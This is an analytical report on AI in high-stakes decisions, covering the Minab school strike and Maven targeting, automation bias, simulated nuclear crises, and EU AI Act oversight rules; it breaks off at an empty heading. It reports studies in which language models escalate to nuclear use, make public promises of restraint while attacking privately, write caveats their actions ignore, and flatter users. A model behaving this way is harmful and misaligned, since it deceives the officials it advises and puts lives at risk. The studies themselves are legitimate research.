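The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall appeared between the two at some point from 2013 to 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The school also had its own website. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, a UN fact-finding mission listed other public evidence that the building was a school, including children's murals, school signs and playgrounds.

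The evidence that US forces hit the school is strong. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and verified videos, which indicated a precision strike at about the same time as attacks on the base. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that an independent weapons inspector identified fragments from the site as parts of Tomahawk missiles, which Iran is not known to have. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the base.

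The US government has not accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the campaign, told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base. The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school.

Nobody has made a final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Just Security gives at least 165, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, including about 120 schoolchildren, and Bloomberg later reported that 123 children had died. Several of these figures come from Iranian authorities, so their similarity does not independently confirm them.

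In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), Sara Hossain, the chair of the UN mission, explains that investigators interviewed 73 witnesses but could not enter Iran. They asked whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" each finding, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

### An old record and a short deadline

The United States prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which Klare describes as a data-fusion and decision-support program. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, and it ranks targets and recommends weapons. It includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times describes a smaller role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest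 but did not directly create targets. Admiral Cooper said that humans made the final decisions about what to attack.

Most of what outsiders know about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials. In September 2026, Bloomberg published an account from officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* retells that account in detail. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* attributes a similar account to the Washington Post, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes one to the Los Angeles Times. Bloomberg, the Post and the Times may have relied on the same officials.

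By this account, US intelligence databases still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the old classification stayed in place for almost seven more years.

Shortly before the war, diplomatic talks collapsed and the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, and US forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Maven made this pace possible. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes.

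Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the school as a target, and confidence that it was a military site remained high throughout. If each group had an independent 50% chance of noticing the mistake, it would get past all five only about 3% of the time. But if they all relied on the same database entry, the later reviews would add very little. Comparing recent satellite photographs with older ones would have been a separate check, but Semafor's sources did not know whether anybody had asked for that comparison.

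Central Command also had a team assigned to look for risks to civilians, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. If the team had three days to check 1,000 targets and each person worked 12 hours a day, ten people could spend about 22 minutes on each target, but one person could spend only about two. The full team would still have been rushed, but 22 minutes is long enough to look at a recent photograph and search for a school's website.

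Officials cited by Bloomberg also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

### Two accounts that fit poorly

In July 2026, three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the officials as senior. If the sources are right, at least some people in charge knew from the warnings that the records might be out of date and took the risk anyway, rather than being misled by the lack of a computer alert.

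According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission reported that the United States had based the attack on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both this and Bloomberg's account could be true if the report of a commander drew attention to the building and the old record seemed to confirm that it was military. The two errors still call for different checks, because a satellite photograph can reveal a playground but usually can't show whether a particular man is indoors.

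The mission also concluded that US forces had gone beyond negligence, because they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' confidence that the site was military, unless people other than the reviewers knew of the risk. CNN's sources support that possibility. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

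### Why a missing alert can cause an omission error

If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff made an omission error, like the students in Skitka's flight simulator. They assumed Maven would have flagged any problem with the record, so they didn't check whether it was still accurate, even though evidence of the problem was available elsewhere.

The more likely a system is to flag a real problem, the more a missing alert should reassure its user. Suppose that 5% of the records for 1,000 targets are out of date. If the system flags 90% of these 50 records, five remain unflagged, and the chance that an unflagged target's record is out of date falls to about 0.5%. If the system does not check the age of records, all 50 go unflagged and the chance stays at 5%. An officer looking at an unflagged target sees no warning in either case, so cannot tell from the screen which chance applies.

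Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If Maven was not meant to find outdated records, the staff relied on a function it did not have. The students in the simulator had more reason to rely on their aid, which was supposed to alert them to events and usually did.

Someone who had watched Maven combine data and rank targets quickly might well assume that it also checked the data. Lee and See would call this trust of low specificity, because the person applies one opinion of the system to all its parts. Even Maven's intended functions needed checking. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that it identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time.

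After the strike, Palantir built tools for Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, search for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Palantir could evidently build such a check, but that does not prove it had promised one before the strike. To decide who was at fault for the misunderstanding, investigators would need to know what the contract required and what Palantir and the military had told users about Maven's limits.

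The staff may also have made a commission error. If Maven recommended the school as a target and they approved it despite the public evidence, they followed wrong advice. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated and ranked targets during the campaign, but no public evidence shows exactly what it did with the school.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In both cases, the Patriot system had wrongly classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

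British Ministry of Defence investigators found that the Tornado's flight path had matched the system's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The battery's crew lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the air traffic, and they had about a minute to decide. The investigators found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but that their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had covered false alarms too little. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

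This resembles a commission error, but the crew had very little usable contrary evidence. The people who set the procedures had much more. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach was meant for heavy missile attacks, but in the 2003 campaign Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

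With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate would produce many false alarms. If all those flights had passed within range and the system had mistaken 1 in 5,000 for a missile, it would have given about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong almost half the time. The commanders could have foreseen this before the war, but a crew with one minute to respond could not easily have worked it out.

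### What the Vincennes' computer showed

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite the incident as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine, while other writers have cited it as a case of people trusting a machine too much. Some accounts claim that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had identified the aircraft as an airliner.

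The Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support that claim. Aegis could track an aircraft's position, height and speed, but it could not tell an airliner from a fighter. The recorded data showed the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a type of transponder code that civilian flights use. This was good evidence against an attack, but it did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, because military aircraft could send such codes too.

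A crew member reported a different code, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He may have picked it up from another aircraft at the airfield Flight 655 had just left, which served both civilian and military aircraft. Other crew members then reported that Flight 655 was descending towards the ship, although Aegis showed it climbing. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. Their mistake resembled the false memories of the pilots in the engine-fire experiment.

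The crew acted against what the Aegis system showed, but not out of algorithm aversion. They seem to have misread its data rather than distrusted it, and it had made no recommendation for them to reject. The captain had less than four minutes to decide and relied on what his crew told him. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it from a smaller display and call it out. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, recommended changing the displays so that a captain could see the most important data without looking back and forth between screens.

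### How much of Minab was automation bias

Early reports treated human error and AI as competing explanations for the Minab strike. Officials told the New York Times in March that the mistake was probably a common wartime human error rather than the result of new technology, and Semafor's sources also blamed humans. But automation bias is a human error, so these statements do not rule it out. A more useful question is which changes would probably have prevented the strike.

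| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The analyst's 2019 note reaches the targeting database | Staff probably remove the site or check it again |
| Staff have several more weeks | Uncertain, because the reviewers already felt confident |
| The civilian-harm team still has ten people | A better chance that someone finds the school |
| Staff know that Maven does not look for stale records | Some check old records themselves, if they have time |
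| Staff do not have Maven | The record is still wrong, but they can prepare fewer targets |

The stale record probably mattered most. The military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after the CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. US databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left about three years earlier, so checks against them did not reveal the error.

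The orders from above probably come next, because they determined how much checking was possible. The deadline made every other weakness worse. An officer with four minutes per target can't examine ten years of satellite images, even if she knows the system hasn't. She might then rely on Maven because of the deadline rather than because she misunderstands the software. CNN's report of bypassed warnings also points to decisions by people in charge.

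Maven may have contributed in two ways. It let leaders demand far more targets than staff could have prepared by hand, and it would have done so even if everyone had fully understood its limits. It may also have made staff wrongly confident in the records, which is automation bias. To show how much that confidence mattered, investigators would need to know whether similar staff without Maven checked old records more often. Nobody has published such a comparison for Central Command.

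The evidence of automation bias also depends on people with a stake in who is blamed. Officers may prefer to blame software, Palantir has a product to protect, and senior officials may prefer an explanation that leaves out their deadline. The Pentagon could settle some of these doubts by publishing its investigation, including records of who opened the site's file, how long they spent on it and what Maven displayed.

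### From a target list to a minister's decision

A minister who approves a military campaign seldom examines each target, but she can influence how carefully others do. If checking a target properly takes two hours, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours. To finish in three days, the military would need about 56 trained people working 12 hours a day. The minister can ask for this calculation before setting the date. If only 20 people are available, she can allow more than a week, choose fewer targets or accept that some will go unchecked.

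A minister can also ask how many mistakes to expect across the whole list. An adviser might truthfully tell her that each target is 99% certain, but on a list of 1,000 targets that means about ten wrong ones. If she approves the list without asking for that total, she accepts a risk that nobody has explained to her.

The Minab strike is not enough evidence to tell whether Maven makes attacks more or less accurate overall. Investigators examined the strike closely because children died, and the public has no comparable review of the other targets. Staff using Maven may have caught errors elsewhere that they would have missed when working by hand, or there may be other errors that nobody has found. To judge the system, the Pentagon would have to check a random sample of targets, including those that staff rejected, and compare the error rate with that of older methods.

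Many of a minister's decisions are also harder to check than a military target. In Minab, a recent photograph or a web search could have shown that the building was a school. The minister with an hour to vote on peacekeepers has no similar way to check whether her forecast of a 30% chance of renewed fighting is right.

She can still find out how old the model's data are. If the model counts a militia as loyal to the government because of a three-year-old report, she might correct the record by calling the embassy before the vote. That is practical only if someone has told her which old records the forecast depends on most. The date of the model's last run would not help, because a system can produce a new forecast every morning from the same old data.

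## Language models as advisers in international crises

A minister with an hour to decide on peacekeepers could also ask a chatbot. Several leaders say they already use chatbots at work, although the uses they have described are very different from handling an international crisis.

### What leaders have said they ask

On 21 October 2026, President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea posted an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". He wanted the heads of two new agencies that investigate and prosecute crimes to attend cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that this would threaten the independence of agencies that might have to investigate the president or his allies. According to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026), Gemini's answer was that excluding the agency heads would contradict the law that puts the agencies under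 the president's authority.

Opposition politicians then also consulted Gemini and got answers that supported their side. One asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality and received a warning that it could. Another, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question".

The answers may conflict less than they seem. 聯合新聞網's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reprints the post, which cites a provision allowing the heads of some agencies to attend cabinet meetings. The provision helps settle whether they may attend, but the opposition was mainly asking whether they should. The answer also called the critics' argument sophistry, which is political rather than legal language. Lee's post did not include his question, so readers can't tell whether he asked for a rebuttal or a neutral summary.

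There is no sign that Gemini changed Lee's mind. Since January he had been calling for the agency heads to attend, and his office said he had used Gemini only to check facts about the law. He may use chatbots more widely. Before taking office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

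In August 2025, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told a business newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should consider doing the opposite. His spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into them. President Trump said in September 2026 that he used AI but declined to explain how, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026). Without a record of the questions and answers, outsiders can't tell how often a chatbot has changed a leader's decision.

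### Models playing leaders

In much of the research on language models in crises, the models make the decisions themselves. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model act as fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior. AI companies have since replaced all of these models.

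In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed simulation with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once.

In each turn, a model first wrote an assessment of the situation and of its own judgment. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, so it could promise restraint and then attack. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

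The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The figures for all-out war come from only three cases. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but Payne reports that each time it had chosen a lesser nuclear action, which the accident rule then escalated. Some of his footnotes wrongly describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice.

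No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option they used was "Return to Start Line", which made up about 7% of their choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

Payne suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design of the game may also have discouraged concessions, since every game had a winner and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A player in such a contest gains little by conceding, whereas a real government may be better off if a concession prevents a war.

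GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it faced a deadline. It won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, where it typically went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, a ministry that had tested a model only without time pressure might be surprised by the advice it gave under a deadline.

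The models' written caveats were also a poor guide to what they did. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation, and in the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. A minister who reads a similar caveat shouldn't assume that the recommendation reflects it.

### Models asked for a recommendation

Two studies from August 2026 are closer to the minister's situation, because the model recommended an action instead of playing the leader. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, varying which country had to decide. It asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 responses.

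In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Choosing at random would have given 40%. Nearly all the nuclear recommendations were threats, and every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The researchers had no correct answers or human experts for comparison, so the results can't show whether 8% or 23% is too high.

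The models often changed their advice when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks once will probably not see it, but a colleague who asks the same question might bring that recommendation to a meeting.

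The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. They recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that these differences may partly reflect real strategy rather than bias, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

The other study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), tested whether the language of a question affects the models' advice. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with its neighbour Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win, a nuclear launch would bring immediate victory, and Beta could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians. Each model answered 30 times in each language.

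In one version, Alpha already held 55% of the resource and Beta 10%, so Alpha would win without a launch. The table shows how often five of the models recommended a launch anyway.

| Model | English | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% |

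The other four models recommended a launch in 68% to 100% of their answers in these languages.

Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt with an added instruction about which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. He suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may carry more associations with their victims. But adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so a seemingly redundant instruction can affect the recommendation almost as much as the choice of language.

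Switching to Japanese had little or no effect on most of the other models, so it is not a general safety measure. Avoiding English is not one either, since Gemini Pro recommended a launch more often in French. Two governments could therefore put the same question to the same model in their own languages and get opposite advice.

### The same model in three tests

All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. In Payne's games, according to his main account, it never chose all-out nuclear war. In Jensen and colleagues' study, it recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. In Touchent's scenarios, it recommended a launch in all 90 English runs, including those in which Alpha was already winning.

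The differences probably come largely from the tasks. Touchent deliberately left the human toll out of his prompt and told the model to win. An official might leave it out by accident, because everyone in the room takes for granted that it matters, and get advice that ignores it.

Officials may also be able to make a model more cautious by changing the wording of its prompt. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking the model to write down ways to reduce the risk of escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut the score by up to 48%.

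Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They showed that simple instructions can change a model's behaviour, but they tested only one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A lower escalation score doesn't always mean better advice. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was restrained and its opponents took advantage of it. A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer either. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to Jensen's crisis questions but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

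None of these studies covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the summer and autumn of 2026, so the results can't show whether those models are more or less restrained than the ones tested.

### A model playing a leader is not a leader taking advice

These simulations leave out the person who would read the advice. A minister would probably reject a proposal to destroy a defenceless neighbour, so the most alarming results may matter least in practice. She might find it harder to notice if a model left a ceasefire proposal off its list of options, or described an ambiguous troop movement as preparation for an attack. Jensen and colleagues warn that models may shape the options and assessments that reach leaders, and call for studies of people and models working together.

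To find out whether such advice improves decisions, researchers could give officials the same crisis briefing and randomly choose which of them also receive a model's recommendation. The trial of physicians who used a language model for diagnosis had a similar design.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 991 people made political and economic forecasts with the help of a chatbot. Those who could consult a model instructed to forecast well were about a quarter more accurate than a comparison group whose weaker chatbot gave no forecasts. A model instructed to be overconfident helped almost as much, so some of the benefit may have come from talking the question through rather than from the quality of the advice. Probably few of the participants were officials, and none was making a real decision about military force.

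### How the advice can mislead

A chatbot may tell a leader what she wants to hear. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better. The Korean dispute looks like an example, but the politicians asked different questions, so it doesn't prove that Gemini flattered them. A minister's staff could check for flattery by asking about the same plan twice, presenting it once as hers and once as a rival's. If the model praises the plan only when it is presented as hers, its approval is weak evidence that the plan is good.

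Fluent prose can also hide a weak inference. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude wrote that this suggested "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude's comment reads like an intelligence assessment, but its only evidence was the unfulfilled threat, which could also have meant that GPT-5.2 was waiting.

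Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal such problems. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, cite evidence that a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. A minister might find an error in the explanation, but finding none does not show that the recommendation is sound.

Models can also be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In an earlier experiment with almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that the techniques that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. Neither study tested ministers hearing advice about a crisis. But if models can become more persuasive while becoming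 less accurate, a minister who finds a model's case convincing has learned little about whether it is right.

### Many governments, few models

Lee and his opponents all consulted Gemini. States could also end up consulting the same model, because only a few companies make the leading ones. Suppose five governments vote by majority on whether to send a mission, and each follows an adviser that is wrong in 10% of such cases. The majority will be wrong in about 0.9% of cases if the advisers' errors are independent, but in 10% if all five governments get the same answer from the same model.

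Consulting several models helps only if they differ. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their patterns of advice. But no pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek its own nuclear weapons, and nearly every answer was no. That may be good advice, but a second model's agreement would add very little evidence for it.

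An opponent can consult the same model. Its analysts could describe the crisis as the minister would and get some idea of the advice she is receiving. A company can also change its model without notice, which could alter the advice to many governments at once.

Two governments that ask the same language model what a treaty clause means and get the same reading might sometimes avoid a misunderstanding, much as delegates did when they worked from a shared model of acid rain. However, diplomats cannot inspect a commercial chatbot's data and assumptions as those delegates could with their model, so a government has less reason to accept the chatbot's reading, especially if the company that makes it is based in the other side's country.

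### Testing a recommendation without a right answer

A minister who receives advice about a vote has no correct answer to check it against. Vardi and Sedoc propose testing how far the recommendation holds up when the question changes. They call the range of circumstances that support a recommendation its "epistemic warrant" and estimate it with four sets of tests.

Suppose a model recommends a small observer mission over a full peacekeeping force. The minister's staff could test that advice as follows:

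- **Repetition.** They ask the same question several times.
- **Rewording.** They change details that should not matter, such as the order of the two options.
- **Added detail.** They make the situation more specific, for example by adding that one militia has rejected the ceasefire.
- **Related cases.** They ask about a similar ceasefire elsewhere, or about peacekeeping more generally.

If repeating or rewording the question changes the recommendation, the recommendation has no warrant. If it passes those tests but adding a reasonable detail changes it, its warrant is conditional. It has basic warrant if it fails only in related cases, and strong warrant if it passes every test.

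A conditional result may be the most useful to a minister. If the model switches to recommending a full force whenever a militia rejects the ceasefire, her staff know to find out before the vote whether a militia is likely to reject it. Even the first test would have been hard for the models in Jensen's study, since their five answers disagreed on more than half of the crisis questions. However, those questions had five options, while Vardi and Sedoc tested choices between two.

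Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on 140 questions. For 40 of them, experts had assessed in advance how much warrant a recommendation should have. The average rating rose or stayed the same with each higher expert category for all six models tested. On the other 100 questions, people agreed with one another more when the rating was higher, and this association was statistically significant for six of seven models. This suggests that the tests measure something meaningful, although people can agree and still be wrong.

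The method measures how stable a recommendation is, and a bad recommendation can be very stable. In Touchent's study, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear launch in every English run, whether Alpha was losing, level or far ahead. It would have scored well when the prompt was repeated and when that detail was added. The result also depends on who decides which changes are reasonable, and Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined. A minister could treat a failed test as a reason to distrust the advice, but she would need other reasons to accept advice that passed.

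### What a minister could gain

Language models can examine a plan faster and from more angles than a small staff can. In Payne's 21 games, the models wrote about 780,000 words of strategic reasoning, roughly three times the number in the recorded meetings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Writing more does not make the advice better, but an official could use that capacity to ask how a plan might look to the opposing general, a neighbouring government or the troops who would carry it out. She could then ask for twenty more objections without tiring a colleague.

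Using a model to criticize plans is safer than using it to recommend them because its mistakes usually do less harm. If nine out of ten objections are worthless, the staff lose some time but may learn from the tenth that the only airport floods in April. If the model recommends the wrong mission, the minister could send troops into a war. Criticism is also close to the second opinion that Kristersson described. However, a model may miss the same flaw as the staff, and reading weak objections takes time they could spend calling the embassy.

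Forecasting offers better evidence, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

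In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model it had tested, GPT-4.5. Forecasts that always missed by 28 and 32 percentage points, respectively, would get about the same scores. The institute estimated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. In another contest that summer, the Metaculus Cup, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants.

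Companies have released much stronger models since then, so the gap may already have closed. The minister could reasonably give weight to a model with such a record when she asks whether fighting will resume within three months. But she would need to know how it had scored on ceasefires, because a good average could come mostly from questions about prices and elections, which offer far more past cases to learn from.

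## Laws and rules that require human oversight

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal rules on human oversight of AI. It names automation bias and requires companies to design some systems so that users can guard against it. However, the Act would probably not cover a minister who asks a chatbot about peacekeepers, and it leaves out most of the other tools that governments use to decide about war, debt and famine.

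### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a system classed as high-risk to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both.

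Suppose an asylum office buys a tool that compares applicants' accounts with records of past events. The provider might add a screen showing which records the tool used, and tell the office to have a caseworker read every file. The provider must also make it possible for that caseworker, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the tool can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
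- stay aware that she may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it at all
- stop it safely.

The second item names automation bias and applies especially to tools that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. Awareness probably prevents only some of the errors, since teaching Skitka's students about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

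Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses too much on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of automation bias. An asylum office, for example, decides how many files a caseworker must finish in a day, and the company that sold the tool can't change that. The Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect it to be hard to enforce.

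When a system identifies people at a distance, such as from camera footage of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Pairs of students did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight simulator, but they worked together, so separate checks might catch more errors. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border guards are likely to be among the main users of these systems, so the waiver could remove much of the protection.

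Regulators also have no clear standard for judging whether oversight is effective, or whether an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes. A regulator could plant errors in the tool's output and count how many the caseworker catches. If she catches 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If she catches 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but she has to review 2,000 cases if only one in 20 contains an error. Planting errors more often would save time, but it might make her more alert than she is in her normal work, because people check an aid more carefully after seeing it fail.

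### Delayed dates and excluded tools

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The listed uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

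Even then, the Act will not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the EU's explanation that public international law is a more suitable framework for military matters. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, the Act still applies to a police force that shares a system for analysing satellite images with an army. But Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover.

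International organisations get a narrower exemption. It covers AI they use under agreements with the EU or its member states for law enforcement and judicial cooperation, provided they adequately protect people's rights.

Many tools for global governance fall outside Article 14 for a simpler reason, which is that their uses are not on the high-risk list.

| Tool | Does Article 14 apply? | Main reason |
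|---|---|---|
| Maven or a missile-warning system | No | Military use |
| A foreign ministry's forecast of whether a ceasefire will hold | Probably not | Foreign policy is not on the list, and the national security exemption may apply |
| IMF debt forecasts, famine warnings and flood triggers | Almost certainly not | Not on the list, and some are not AI |
| A chatbot that a prime minister asks for a second opinion | Probably not | General advice is not on the list |
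| A tool that helps officials decide asylum claims | Yes, from December 2027 | Migration and asylum are on the list |

The law will therefore give an asylum caseworker a stronger claim to a tool she can question than it gives a minister deciding whether to go to war.

### What international texts say

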